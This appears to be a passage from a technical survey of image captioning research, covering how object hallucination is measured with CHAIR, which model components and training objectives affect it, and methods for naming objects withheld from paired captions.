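A captioner might name a fork because something in the picture looks like one, or because "fork" often follows "a plate of food with broccoli and a". Rohrbach and colleagues built two scores to tell these causes apart.

To measure image consistency, they trained a classifier to predict which MSCOCO objects are in an image, using the same visual features as the captioners. The score is the average probability P(w | I) that the classifier gave to each hallucinated object w in image I. A high score means that a model given only the image would tend to make the same mistakes.

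For language consistency, they trained an LSTM on MSCOCO captions to predict the next word from the preceding words alone. They found the rank R(w) of each hallucinated word in its predictions, where 1 is the most likely word. For n hallucinated words, the score is the inverse of the average rank:

language consistency = n / Σ R(w)

If three hallucinated words ranked 1st, 2nd and 9th, the average rank would be 4 and the score 0.25.

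In the broccoli example, the picture has no fork, but the language model's first choice for the last word was "fork". The classifier predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table, so the error came from the language prior, the captioner's expectation of what usually comes next.

Among several versions of TopDown, those that hallucinated more tended to make errors that the language model would also make, while those that hallucinated less made errors closer to the classifier's. On the Robust split, image consistency was lower than on the Karpathy split, while language consistency was similar for all the versions. The researchers suggest that captioners rely heavily on familiar wording when objects appear in new combinations. They also found that FC's errors matched the language model's early in training and the classifier's later, so it seems to have learned to write fluently before it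 learned to use the image.

The two scores don't separate the causes completely. A classifier trained on MSCOCO can also learn that kitchens usually have sinks, so it may predict a sink from the stove and cupboards. That error would count as consistent with the image, even though nothing in the picture looks like a sink.

### Which parts of TopDown reduce hallucination?

Rohrbach and colleagues made the versions by removing one part of TopDown at a time until it worked like FC. This kept other design choices from affecting the comparison. All five versions used greedy decoding on the Karpathy test set.

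| Version | CHAIRs | CHAIRi | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full TopDown | 10.8 | 7.5 | 103.4 |
| Attention replaced by a plain average over the grid | 14.2 | 9.5 | 99.7 |
| Grid features also removed | 25.7 | 17.8 | 81.3 |
| One LSTM instead of two | 25.7 | 18.2 | 80.2 |
| Image supplied only at the start (FC) | 23.6 | 15.8 | 85.1 |

Removing attention raised CHAIRs by 3.4 points, and removing the grid features raised it by another 11.5. The version without attention still learned a representation of each part of the grid before averaging them, while the version without grid features received only a single average computed in advance. Most of the benefit usually credited to attention therefore seems to come from detailed image features, and less from choosing where to look for each word.

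In the last step, supplying the image only once instead of at every word reduced hallucination slightly. This was unexpected, because a captioner that receives the image at every word should be less likely to forget what is in it. The same pattern appeared among the complete captioners. LRCN, which receives the image at every word, had a CHAIRs of 17.7%, compared with 15.4% for FC. The researchers suggest that captioners without spatial features may overfit to the image vector when they receive it repeatedly.

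### One false object can lead to another

Hallucinated objects tend to come late in a caption, at the sixth word on average in sentences of about nine words. They often follow particular words, such as "sitting" and "top" before a dining table, "kitchen" before a sink and "laying" before a bed. Furniture makes up 20% to 50% of all hallucinated objects, depending on the captioner. Which object is hallucinated also depends on the other objects in the picture, since captioners tend to add a laptop to pictures of cats and a chair to pictures of dogs.

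Rohrbach and colleagues tested how a false object affects the rest of the sentence by making a version of TopDown that could not hallucinate listed objects. At each step, it gave a very low probability to the name of any listed object missing from the image. With greedy decoding, its caption matched ordinary TopDown's word for word until ordinary TopDown named an absent object. The words after that name differed 47.3% of the time.

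Changing any word would produce some of those differences, so 47.3% isn't the rate at which one hallucination causes another. But the team did find such cases, including a hallucinated cat that led to a chair and a hallucinated dog that led to a frisbee. The decoder receives its own earlier words as input, so a hallucinated "dog" affects its later word choices in the same way as a correct one.

### What carries over to withheld objects

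All of these experiments used the Karpathy and Robust splits, where the training captions included the correct word for every object. The Novel Object split leaves some of these words out of training, which probably changes the causes of some errors.

When a captioner calls zebras "giraffes", the error may come as much from the image as from the language prior. The image shows large animals on grass, and "giraffe" is probably the closest name the captioner has learned for such a scene. Whether the error counts as consistent with the image depends on how the classifier used to measure consistency was trained. A classifier trained on labelled zebras would probably give "giraffe" a low probability, while one that had never seen them labelled might give it a high probability. Anyone measuring image consistency on this split would have to decide which labels the classifier may use.

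The effect of one false word on the next should carry over, because the decoder chooses each word based on the ones before it. Once a captioner has written "giraffes", it is more likely to continue with words that appear with "giraffes" in its training captions. The benefit of detailed image features should carry over only in part. They could help the captioner avoid adding a bench or a surfboard, but they can't link stripes to the word "zebra" without training examples that contain the word. Nobody seems to have tested these predictions on the Novel Object split.

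### Training on CIDEr can raise hallucination more than the split does

Self-critical training, which rewards captions for a high CIDEr score, changes hallucination even when no objects are withheld. Rohrbach and colleagues compared it with cross-entropy training on the Karpathy split. TopDown-BB in the table is the version of TopDown that takes its regions from an object detector.

| Captioner | CHAIRs, cross-entropy | CHAIRs, self-critical | CIDEr, cross-entropy | CIDEr, self-critical |
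|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN | 17.7 | 17.7 | 90.8 | 93.0 |
| FC | 15.4 | 14.4 | 95.8 | 103.9 |
| Att2In | 10.8 | 12.2 | 102.0 | 106.7 |
| TopDown | 8.4 | 13.6 | 107.6 | 117.2 |
| TopDown-BB | 8.3 | 10.4 | 113.7 | 120.6 |

The new training objective improved CIDEr for all five captioners but worsened CHAIRs for three, including the two with the best CIDEr scores. On CIDEr alone, it would look like a clear improvement. For TopDown, the objective added 5.2 points to CHAIRs, while the Novel Object split added 3.7.

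Beam search accounts for some of the increase. After self-critical training, Att2In's CHAIRs was 12.2% with a beam of 5 but 10.8% with greedy decoding. Captioners trained with cross-entropy hallucinated less with a beam of 5 than with greedy decoding.

Adversarial training had the reverse effect. In this method, a second network learns to distinguish generated captions from human ones, and the captioner learns to fool it. This lowered one captioner's CHAIRs from 10.7% to 8.2%, but it also lowered CIDEr from 100.4 to 79.3. Rohrbach and colleagues suggest that mentioning an object absent from the image makes a caption easy to identify as machine-written, so the captioner learns to avoid such mentions.

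The link is also weak for individual captions. The team calculated the Pearson correlation between each standard score and the absence of hallucination, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

| Standard score | TopDown | Att2In | FC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPICE | 0.215 | 0.284 | 0.318 |
| CIDEr | 0.185 | 0.228 | 0.258 |
| METEOR | 0.168 | 0.210 | 0.240 |

Even the highest correlation, 0.318, means SPICE accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in hallucination. The correlations are lowest for TopDown, which hallucinates least of the three captioners.

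CHAIR added some information about which captions people prefer. Workers rated captions from five captioners for 500 images on a scale of 1 to 5. Adding 1 − CHAIRs to CIDEr raised its correlation with their ratings from 0.282 to 0.321. METEOR and SPICE improved by similar amounts. These gains are small, so CHAIR is more useful as a separate check on truthfulness than as a measure of overall quality.

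### Changing which objects appear together in training

If captioners mention surfboards that aren't there because surfboards and beaches often appear together, breaking up such pairs in training should reduce these errors. Biten and colleagues tried this with Up-Down and with AoA, a newer transformer-based captioner.

They gave each captioner a list of the objects in the picture as an extra input. Then, for about half the training examples, they replaced one object in both the caption and the list but left the visual features unchanged. For example, "A person is playing with a dog" might become "a fork is playing with a dog".

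They tested three ways of choosing the new object. The simplest gave every object an equal chance. The second favoured objects that rarely appeared with the one that stayed in the caption. If Mᵢₖ is the number of times objects i and k appear together, the chance of choosing k to go with i is proportional to 1/Mᵢₖ. The third used the same rule but updated the counts after every replacement, so that it didn't keep choosing the same rare pairs. This method gave the lowest or joint-lowest CHAIR scores.

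| Captioner | CHAIRs, original | With object labels | With labels and updated replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up-Down | 10.1 | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| AoA | 9.1 | 7.1 | 6.2 |

These results are for cross-entropy training on the Karpathy split. Most of the improvement came from the labels, which accounted for 3.7 of the 4.2 points for Up-Down and 2.0 of the 2.9 for AoA. The replacements helped more when the team supplied perfect labels at test time instead of a detector's output, lowering AoA's CHAIRs from 4.4% with labels alone to 2.7%.

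Biten and colleagues conclude that making object pairs more even reduces hallucination. But the replacements also train the captioner to rely more on the labels than on the picture, since a "fork" in the caption matches the labels while the visual features still show a person. Their test supports this. With the visual features removed, Up-Down had a CHAIRs of 35.8% after training with labels alone and 20.2% after training with updated replacements. So the experiment can't show how much of the reduction comes from the more even pairs.

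Their results on unusual pictures give more direct evidence that co-occurrence matters. Of the test images, 23.6% contain at least two objects that appeared together fewer than 200 times in MSCOCO. The original Up-Down captioner's CHAIRs was 12.0% on these images, compared with 10.1% overall. For AoA the figures were 10.7% and 9.1%. Both increases are smaller than the rise on the Robust split.

The labels also changed the effect of self-critical training, which raised CHAIRs from 10.1% to 11.9% for the original Up-Down captioner but lowered it from 6.4% to 5.9% for the version with labels. Training on CIDEr doesn't have to increase hallucination if the captioner has good information about which objects are present.

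### No later CHAIR results on the split

Nobody seems to have published another CHAIR score for the Novel Object split since 2018. Zohourianshahzadi and Kalita (2020), in *Neural Twins Talk*, retrained Neural Baby Talk and their own variant on the Karpathy, Robust and Novel Object splits, but reported only standard caption scores. *ECOL-R* and Bujimalla and colleagues report F1 and caption scores on held-out COCO, but don't measure hallucination. *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* uses CHAIR, but on the Karpathy test set and nocaps.

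Scores from other papers can't fill the gap, because they vary too much even for the same design on the same test set. Up-Down's CHAIRs on the Karpathy test set is 8.3% in Rohrbach and colleagues' cross-entropy results, 10.1% in Biten and colleagues', and 13.7% in *Deconfounded Image Captioning* (2020). Differences in training and decoding probably explain much of this variation. The 5.4-point range is larger than the rise on the Novel Object split, so only comparisons within one paper are informative.

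CHAIR is still used in 2026, but mostly for a different task. *SAGE* (2026) samples 500 MSCOCO validation images and asks large vision-language models to describe them in detail. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) uses a similar prompt and allows up to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention* (2024) warns that CHAIR depends heavily on length, because longer descriptions give a model more chances to make a mistake. Rohrbach and colleagues found no obvious link between length and hallucination, but their captions averaged only about nine words. A current model's score on a long description therefore can't be compared with TopDown's 8.4% or 12.1%.

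## Can a captioner borrow from words for similar objects?

A captioner trained without zebra captions never learns how to use "zebra" in a sentence, though it does learn how to use "giraffe". The earliest methods for held-out COCO therefore gave the missing word the sentence patterns of a similar, familiar word and relied on an image classifier to tell the two objects apart.

### Training the Deep Compositional Captioner

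Hendricks and colleagues train their captioner in three stages. In the first, they train the image classifier and the language model separately, without paired data. The classifier, called the lexical classifier, detects several hundred concepts: common nouns, verbs and adjectives from the captions, plus the withheld objects. Each concept has a separate probability in the list f_I, so "alpaca", "green" and "stands" can all score highly for the same photograph.

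The language model is an LSTM, and its features f_L combine a vector for the latest word with the LSTM's output.

In the second stage, the reduced paired data train the linear layer that joins the two networks:

p = softmax(f_I W_I + f_L W_L + b)

Each word in the vocabulary has its own column in W_I and W_L and its own entry in b. Because the layer is linear, it is easy to see which weights affect which word. The captioner never learns to write "zebra" from paired training, so the third stage sets that word's weights by hand, using those of a similar word.

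### Copying "sheep" to "alpaca"

The paper illustrates this step with an alpaca as the new object and a sheep as the similar object that the captioner can already describe. The similar word is the one whose word2vec vector is closest to the new word's, among words that have an output in the lexical classifier.

Direct transfer first copies the "sheep" columns of W_I and W_L and the "sheep" entry of b into the places for "alpaca". The two words would then always get the same score, so it makes two corrections to W_I. It uses the strong weight from the classifier's sheep output to the word "sheep" as the weight from the alpaca output to the word "alpaca". It also sets to zero the weights from the sheep output to "alpaca" and from the alpaca output to "sheep", because seeing a sheep is no reason to write "alpaca".

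Here is the change to W_I with invented weights:

| Classifier output | "sheep", before | "alpaca", after copying | "alpaca", corrected | "sheep", corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sheep | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| alpaca | 1 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| grass | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Suppose the classifier gives a photograph probabilities of 0.8 for alpaca, 0.3 for sheep and 0.9 for grass. The image part of the score is then 6 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.9 = 6.6 for "alpaca" and 6 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.9 = 3.6 for "sheep". The language part is identical for both words, because their columns in W_L and entries in b are the same. Everything they share cancels out, which leaves

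s(alpaca) − s(sheep) = w (f_alpaca − f_sheep),

where w is the copied weight, 6 in this example. The difference is 3, so "alpaca" is about 20 times as probable as "sheep".

In the equation, the familiar word determines where in a sentence the new word can appear, and the classifier alone determines which of the two is used. The error therefore came from the classifier when the Deep Compositional Captioner described a photograph of an alpaca as "A sheep standing in a field with a fence".

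However, direct transfer can change the rest of the caption as well as the noun. It changes the weights for choosing a word but not the vector that the LSTM receives after choosing it, which the language model learned from text about the new object. When Hendricks and colleagues copied the weights for "vase" to "candelabra", the caption changed from "A table with a vase of flowers in it" to "A candelabra is sitting on a table in a room."

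### Delta transfer

Direct transfer overwrites whatever the language model had learned about when to write "alpaca". Delta transfer keeps those weights and copies only the change that caption training made to "sheep":

Δ = W_L,caption[sheep] − W_L,text[sheep]

W_L,caption[alpaca] = W_L,text[alpaca] + Δ

The image weights have no text-only version to compare with, so the method still copies them directly.

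Delta transfer sounds like the better idea, but it scored lower:

| Captioner | Held-out F1 | METEOR | BLEU-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transfer | 0 | 19.9 | 62.99 |
| Delta transfer | 34.89 | 20.86 | 64.00 |
| Direct transfer | 39.78 | 21.00 | 64.40 |
| Trained on all captions | 54.81 | 23.98 | 69.36 |

One possible reason is that direct transfer gives the new word the same language score as the familiar one, while delta transfer can give it a lower one. Averaging the weights of the 5 or 15 closest words didn't help either method. Delta transfer's F1 stayed within 0.3 points of its original value, and direct transfer did much worse.

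Direct transfer reached 73% of the fully trained model's F1 but recovered only about a quarter of the METEOR points lost by withholding the captions. A caption can name the right object and still describe the scene around it badly. For one kitchen photograph, the fully trained model's caption placed a white microwave oven on top of a counter, while the Deep Compositional Captioner's caption placed the microwave on a brick wall.

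These scores come from favourable conditions, since the classifier learned the eight objects from MSCOCO photographs and the language model was trained on MSCOCO captions about them. The source of the images mattered more than the source of the text. F1 fell to 33.60 when photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, replaced the MSCOCO photographs of the eight objects, and was 34.94 when 60 million sentences from Wikipedia and British English collections also replaced the captions.

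The captioner needs some text that contains the new word. Without such text, the captioner could still insert "zebra", but it produced captions such as "A zebra with several zebra and zebra of zebra."

### Four kinds of error

Hendricks and colleagues also tried the method on 642 ImageNet objects that don't appear in MSCOCO, and it described 335 new words. ImageNet has no reference captions, so they inspected the results by eye and listed four common errors, without counting how often each occurred.

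- **The new object is missing.** A photograph with a life jacket became "A group of people sitting on a bench."
- **The grammar is wrong.** The captioner wrote "A woman is playing gymnastics on a gymnastics court", having copied "gymnastics" from "tennis".
- **The caption includes a hallucinated object.** The surfboard in the snorkel caption is their example.
- **The description is irrelevant.** The caption names none of the main objects correctly.

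Borrowing can itself cause hallucination. Captions of chapels, fortresses and watchtowers often mentioned a clock. Hendricks and colleagues think this happened because the method borrowed from words such as "tower" and "building", and MSCOCO photographs of towers and buildings often include clocks. If so, the new word takes on the old word's associations with other objects as well as its grammar.

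Plain backgrounds caused other false additions. For one photograph of a chainsaw, the captioner described a man on a bench with a chainsaw, although neither the man nor the bench was in the photograph. The researchers suggest that when only one object strongly activates the classifier, the captioner tends to fill the rest of the sentence with objects that aren't there.

### The Novel Object Captioner

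Venugopalan and colleagues removed the copying step. Their Novel Object Captioner also has an image network and a language model, but each produces a score for every word in a shared vocabulary of 72,700 words. The captioner adds the two scores:

p(w) = softmax(f_LM(w) + f_IM(w))

Here f_LM depends on the preceding words and f_IM on the image. With W_I, the model could learn to link a detected zebra to the word "zebra" only from images paired with captions. This design avoids that problem because the image network's zebra output is itself the image score for "zebra", and training on labelled photographs without captions can raise it.

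The language model borrows from similar words through GloVe vectors, which, like word2vec vectors, are similar for words that people use in similar ways. It uses these vectors both to represent each input word and to score the next word. In simplified form, a word's language score is g_w · h, where g_w is the word's GloVe vector and h is a vector the LSTM computes from the sentence so far. If "zebra" and "giraffe" have similar vectors, they get similar scores after any sentence opening, so nobody has to choose a word to copy from.

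Training on captions alone would gradually undo this, because the reduced captions never reward "zebra". The captioner therefore trains on three losses at once:

L = L_CM + L_IM + L_LM

L_CM is the usual caption loss on the reduced paired data. L_IM measures how well the image network labels images, including images of the withheld objects, and L_LM measures how well the language model predicts plain text. All three losses update the same parameters, so the labelled images and text keep raising the probability of "zebra" while the captions lower it. Doubling the weight of the image or text loss lowered both F1 and METEOR.

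### Which parts of it matter?

Venugopalan and colleagues tested versions of their model with parts removed. All scores in this table use a beam of 1, including the full model's score, which differs from the 48.79 they report as their main result.

| Version | Held-out F1 | METEOR |
|---|---|---|
| No GloVe vectors and no text pretraining | 14.41 | 15.78 |
| No image or text loss during caption training | 25.38 | 19.80 |
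| The same, with the image network frozen | 39.70 | 18.91 |
| No text pretraining | 47.02 | 19.69 |
| Full model | 50.51 | 20.69 |

Freezing the image network raised F1 from 25.38 to 39.70, which shows how much the network forgets when it trains only on captions without the eight objects. Freezing also stops the network from adapting to captioning. A model trained with the extra losses scored higher because they let the network adapt without forgetting.

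The GloVe vectors made the largest difference. The first and fourth versions differ only in whether they use them, and using them raised F1 from 14.41 to 47.02. Venugopalan and colleagues conclude that the vectors matter less than joint training, because the Deep Compositional Captioner scored slightly lower with GloVe (38.04) than with word2vec (39.78). But that test changed only how that captioner chose a word to copy from. The newer model benefits from using the vectors to read and score words, which the test didn't cover.

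The Novel Object Captioner's advantage over copying also depends on the training data. With MSCOCO images and text, it led by nearly 11 points of F1. In the more realistic setting of ImageNet images and outside text, it led by less than two points, at 36.50 against 34.94, and wrote worse sentences, with a METEOR of 17.56 against 20.66. Even LRCN, which never names the withheld objects, had a METEOR of 19.33.

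### Hundreds of ImageNet objects, and what people thought

The newer captioner had a clearer advantage on 638 ImageNet objects missing from MSCOCO. It correctly named 582 of them (91%) in at least one caption, compared with 363 (57%) for the Deep Compositional Captioner. One correct caption per object is a low bar, though, and averaged over the objects, the newer captioner correctly named the object in 24.74% of images, compared with 11.08% for the older method.

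The Novel Object Captioner also did better on words that are rare in MSCOCO, such as "bonsai", which appears only five times in the training captions. For 52 rare objects, it used the right word in 35.15% of ImageNet images, compared with 2.93% for a captioner trained only on paired data. The copying method can't be applied directly to these words.

The team then asked people to compare captions from the two methods. They chose three images for each of about 580 objects that at least one method could name, and showed each image to three workers.

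| Judgement | Objects either method can name | Objects both can name |
|---|---|---|
| Novel Object Captioner uses the word better | 43.78% | 34.61% |
| Deep Compositional Captioner uses it better | 25.74% | 34.12% |
| Both use it equally well | 6.10% | 9.35% |
| Neither uses it well | 24.37% | 21.91% |
| Novel Object Captioner describes the image better | 59.84% | 51.04% |
| Deep Compositional Captioner describes it better | 40.16% | 48.96% |

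Workers had almost no preference between the two methods' captions when both methods could name the object. In more than a fifth of these judgements, neither caption used the object's name well. The newer method was better mainly because it could name more objects.

### Estimating a new word from a few photographs

Both methods need text about the new object before training, which is a problem for a product released last week. *Captioning Images with Novel Objects via Online Vocabulary Expansion* (Tanaka and Harada, 2020) instead estimates the new word's vectors from photographs, without retraining the captioner.

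A captioner needs one vector to read each word and another to score it as the next word. Tanaka and Harada first compute an average image feature for every familiar category, using an object detector trained only on those categories. During caption training, they train linear functions to convert each category's image feature into the vectors for its name. They use four functions because singular and plural forms each need a reading vector and a scoring vector.

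To add "zebra" later, someone draws boxes around zebras in a few photographs. The system averages the features of the boxed zebras and passes the result through the trained functions to get vectors for "zebra" and "zebras". If zebras look somewhat like giraffes or horses, the words for these animals should get somewhat similar vectors. This method borrows based on appearance, whereas the earlier methods relied on how people use words.

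The captioner still won't write the new word without help. Tanaka and Harada give new words a low bias so that they don't appear in captions of familiar scenes. They then supply correct tags for the objects in each test image and use constrained beam search, a decoding method that returns only captions containing required words.

The table shows CIDEr on images with withheld objects. The rows for 1 to 50 photographs are averages over 50 random selections.

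| Photographs per new object | All eight objects | Zebra | Bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.7 | 35.7 | 65.7 |
| 1 | 80.9 | 82.0 | 68.6 |
| 5 | 84.0 | 83.7 | 69.5 |
| 10 | 84.4 | 84.7 | 69.4 |
| 50 | 84.6 | 85.2 | 68.4 |
| 1,000 | 84.7 | 84.1 | 67.2 |

Of the 30 points gained, 26.2 came with the first photograph, and using more than five made little difference. But the first row also lacks the required tags, so the 26.2-point gain reflects both a better vector and forcing the right word into the caption. Tanaka and Harada report no test that forces the word in with a random vector, which would separate the two effects. The increase from 80.9 to 84.7 is better evidence that the vectors matter, because the tags were the same in all those rows.

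Having the plural form as well as the singular helped the captioner describe animals that live in groups. With 1,000 photographs, it scored 74.8 on zebra images when it had only the singular and 84.1 when it had both.

Assuming correct tags also favors the method. On *nocaps*, it scored 78.21 on out-of-domain images with correct tags but 66.08 with tags from a detector.

### Where borrowing fails

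Two words with similar vectors can't always be used the same way in a sentence. The caption about a man "playing a racket" came from such a mismatch, since people play tennis but hold a racket. Copying "frisbee" to "trampoline" also led to "A young boy is playing a game of trampoline."

The Deep Compositional Captioner copied its weights for "bus" from "stop", another word that often appears beside it. Hendricks and colleagues found no similar grammatical errors with "bus", but the bad match may still have made the captioner use the word less often. The captioner's F1 on buses was 29.79, while the Novel Object Captioner, which doesn't copy from a single word, reached 68.79. The newer method did worse on couches, however, scoring 25.55 compared with 45.87 for the older one.

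Using GloVe vectors throughout doesn't remove the problem either. The Novel Object Captioner described a javelin thrower as a "javelin player" getting ready to hit a ball, and wrote that a man was holding a caddie in his hand.

Mogadala, Xie and colleagues (2017), in *Describing Natural Images Containing Novel Objects with Knowledge Guided Assitance*, argue that the older method goes wrong because it transfers weights without checking the image. Their captioner transfers them separately for each test image. If it is about to write "giraffe" and a second classifier has detected a zebra, it copies the "giraffe" weights to "zebra" for that image, then restores the original weights.

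By itself, this check had an F1 of 39.8, the same as ordinary direct transfer. F1 rose to 54.5 only when the captioner could also attend to concepts detected in the image, represented by vectors from a knowledge base. Better information about the image therefore seems to have helped more than the timing of the transfer.

The knowledge base also matched objects that appear together but aren't similar. Its five closest matches for "bottle" included a tablecloth, and those for "suitcase" included a hair dryer and a bathtub. Comparing objects by appearance can cause errors too. In Tanaka and Harada's system, "sports uniform" got a vector close to that of "person", presumably because photographs of uniforms usually have people in them.

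Copying is harder for an object with no close relative. The method always finds a nearest word, but that word may be a poor guide to how people describe the object. Venugopalan and colleagues give this as one reason the copying method left 43% of the ImageNet objects unnamed. Poor recognition probably doesn't explain all of these failures, because their own captioner used the same type of image network and named 219 more objects. Held-out COCO rarely tests objects without close relatives, because its withheld objects were deliberately chosen to be similar to objects kept in training.

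### Adding words to newer models

Recent systems still add words in much the same way, usually to teach a model about a user's belongings or pets. *Yo'Chameleon* (2025) trains a special token for a new concept, typically from three to five images. *Gate-and-Merge* (2026) adds a reading vector and a new row of scoring weights for each concept, the same two parts that Tanaka and Harada estimated. It learns them by training and leaves the image encoder unchanged. *Ego* (Seifi, Gardier and colleagues, 2026) avoids the extra training by storing the parts of the model's image representation that best capture the concept for later use.

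A model can also pick up a new name from one example in its prompt. Tür, Kamath and colleagues tested this in *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026), using invented names and five vision-language models, including GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, since surpassed by newer models. The models used the names most readily for invented objects and least readily for familiar ones, such as a chair that the prompt called a "blomwich".

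The models also applied the new names too widely. After ten rounds of removing parts from an object or deforming its shape, people's average agreement that the name still applied fell below 3 on a 7-point scale, while most of the models stayed between 4 and 6. In another test, which used pairs of completely different objects, Qwen2-VL, one of the smaller models, answered in 30% of cases that both could have the same new name.

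## Can an object detector supply the missing word?

The borrowing methods got "zebra" into a caption by giving it the weights or vectors of similar words. An object detector can supply the word more directly. After training on labelled photographs of zebras, it outputs "zebra" as a class label, and the captioner only has to put that word in the right place in the sentence.

Researchers have tried leaving slots in the caption for the detector to fill, letting the decoder copy a label instead of generating a word, and retrieving names from a dictionary. Most of their detectors and classifiers had been trained on MSCOCO images of all 80 categories, so the training labels still included the eight objects held out of the paired captions.

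### Leaving a slot in the sentence

Before neural captioning, systems filled slots in fixed sentence templates with the names of detected objects. The captions matched the picture but sounded unnatural. *Neural Baby Talk* instead uses a neural decoder to generate a new template for each picture.

At each step, the decoder either writes an ordinary word or opens a slot tied to one of the detector's regions. It scores each region i against its current state hₜ:

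uᵢ = wᵀ tanh(W_v vᵢ + W_z hₜ)

The vector vᵢ describes the region's appearance, position and class label. Training sets the values of w, W_v and W_z. A dummy region called the visual sentinel stands for "no region" and gets its score in a similar way. A softmax converts all the scores to probabilities. The probability of an ordinary word is then the sentinel's probability multiplied by the probability that the decoder gives the word.

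For one picture of a dog, the decoder might write "A (region 17) is sitting at a (region 123) with a (region 3)." The detector labels the regions as a dog, a table and a cake. These labels are singular and rather general, so one small network chooses between singular and plural, and another picks a more specific word from a list for that category. Region 17 becomes "puppy", and the caption reads "A puppy is sitting at a table with a cake." An ordinary captioner described the same picture as a dog on a couch with a toy.

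MSCOCO doesn't record which caption word refers to which object. During training, the system therefore treats "puppy" as a slot only if the detector has found a dog roughly where one is labeled. Otherwise it treats "puppy" as an ordinary word. Familiar objects can enter a caption through a slot or as ordinary words, but a held-out object can enter only through a slot because its name isn't in the decoder's vocabulary.

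The system still needs a word vector for each held-out label, so the team borrowed one from another label in the same broad MSCOCO category, such as "car" for "bus".

*Decoupled Novel Object Captioner* removes this last step by replacing every word in the training captions that is also a detector label with the same placeholder. The decoder learns where objects belong in a sentence without learning their names, so it doesn't need a separate vector for "zebra".

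The names come from a memory that the system builds for each image. For each of the four most confident detections, the memory stores the region's visual features as a key kᵢ and its class label as a value. When the decoder writes a placeholder, the system converts the decoder's previous state into a query q. Each label's score is the sum of q · kᵢ over the regions with that label, and the highest-scoring label replaces the placeholder.

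In the paper's example, the decoder writes "a BLANK is looking at a BLANK" for a picture in which the detector has found a dog and a cake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the dog's key is (2, 0) and the cake's is (0, 2). If the first query is (1.5, 0.5), "dog" scores 3 and "cake" scores 1. The decoder's state has changed by the second blank, and a query of (0.5, 1) gives "dog" 1 and "cake" 2. The finished caption is "a dog is looking at a cake".

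This system needs no sentences about the new object. The team argues that such sentences can even mislead a captioner. If every sentence about bass concerns the fish, the captioner might write that a man with a guitar amplifier is eating a bass.

### Finding the slot matters more than filling it

The placeholder system had an average held-out F1 of 57.92. When the team filled each gap with a random choice from the top detections, F1 was still 46.51, and METEOR fell from 21.57 to 20.41. Most of the F1 score therefore came from leaving a gap and having a short list of detected objects. F1 is also lenient here because it measures only whether "zebra" appears in the caption, not whether it's in the right gap.

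With no detections, F1 was 0 and METEOR was 17.52, below the 19.33 of LRCN, because the placeholders stayed in the finished captions.

Neural Baby Talk scored 48.5 with the same image encoder, VGG-16, and 53.2 with a stronger one, ResNet-101. It did worst on small objects. The ResNet-101 version scored 19.0 on rackets, but 74.8 when constrained beam search forced two detected concepts into each caption. The detector had therefore found many of the rackets, but the decoder had left no slot for them. The likely reason is again that people often leave the racket out of tennis captions.

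### Revising a first draft

A captioner without the word "pizza" may still write "food" where "pizza" belongs. In *Cascaded Revision Network for Novel Object Captioning*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2019) use this by having the captioner write a full draft and then replacing the doubtful words.

For each word, a small layer computes a doubt score from the decoder's state:

mₜ = sigmoid(W_m hₜ + b_m)

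The sigmoid function converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and a word becomes a candidate for replacement if its score exceeds 0.15. To train this layer, the team needed captions with slightly wrong words. They made some by replacing the names of known objects with those of similar ones, such as "banana" with "mango" and "umbrella" with "parasol".

In one example, the draft contains "kitchen" and "food", and both get high doubt scores. The system compares the decoder's state at each word with the visual features of the detected objects, and proposes "person" for "kitchen" and "pizza" for "food". A second check compares the words' GloVe vectors. "Person" isn't similar enough to "kitchen", so "kitchen" stays, but "pizza" replaces "food".

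| Version | Held-out F1 | METEOR |
|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 0 | 18.24 |
| Doubtful words replaced by random detected objects | 45.30 | 19.65 |
| Both checks, but no doubt score | 53.31 | 19.26 |
| Visual check only | 56.32 | 20.85 |
| Word-similarity check only | 62.08 | 21.01 |
| Full system | 64.08 | 21.31 |

Adding the visual check to the word-similarity check gained only two points, probably because the held-out objects are similar to familiar ones, and the draft will often name one of these. For an object without a familiar counterpart, the word-similarity check would be less likely to find a similar word in the draft.

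The team also tried a doubt threshold of 0, which allows any word to be replaced. F1 stayed high, but METEOR was low because the names of detected objects overwrote other parts of the sentence.

### Copying a label instead of generating a word

Methods that use slots or drafts write the sentence and name the objects separately. *Incorporating Copying Mechanism in Image Captioning for Learning Novel Objects* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2017) combines the two in a captioner called LSTM-C. At every step, the decoder can generate a word as usual or copy one from the output of an image classifier.

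Each word w has a generation score g(w) and a copying score

c(w) = a(w) δ(w),

where a(w) measures how well the word fits the sentence so far and δ(w) is the classifier's probability that the object is in the image. The final probability of a word depends on which vocabulary contains it:

- If the word appears only in the paired captions, its probability is proportional to exp(g(w)).
- If it appears only among the classifier's labels, its probability is proportional to exp(c(w)).
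- If it appears in both, its probability is proportional to λ exp(g(w)) + (1 − λ) exp(c(w)), with λ set to 0.2.

For a photograph of a cat on a suitcase, LRCN generated "a cat sitting on top of a red chair", while LSTM-C generated "a cat laying on a suitcase". Suppose that after "a cat laying on a", the words "suitcase" and "bus" both fit the sentence with a score of 5. Multiplying by classifier probabilities of 0.9 and 0.02 gives copying scores of 4.5 and 0.1, which makes "suitcase" about 80 times as probable as "bus". An object with a classifier probability of 0 still has a weight of exp(0) = 1, so the classifier makes absent objects unlikely but doesn't rule them out.

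LSTM-C averaged 55.7 on held-out F1. Its fixed λ gives copying the same weight at every step, although "laying" and "on" don't need copying and "suitcase" does. Li, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Pointing Novel Objects in Image Captioning*, replaced λ with a learned switch in a captioner called LSTM-P:

pₜ = sigmoid(G_s wₜ + G_h hₜ + b)

Here wₜ is the vector for the latest word, hₜ is the decoder's state, and training sets G_s, G_h and b. The switch mixes two complete sets of probabilities:

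P(w) = (1 − pₜ) P_generate(w) + pₜ P_copy(w)

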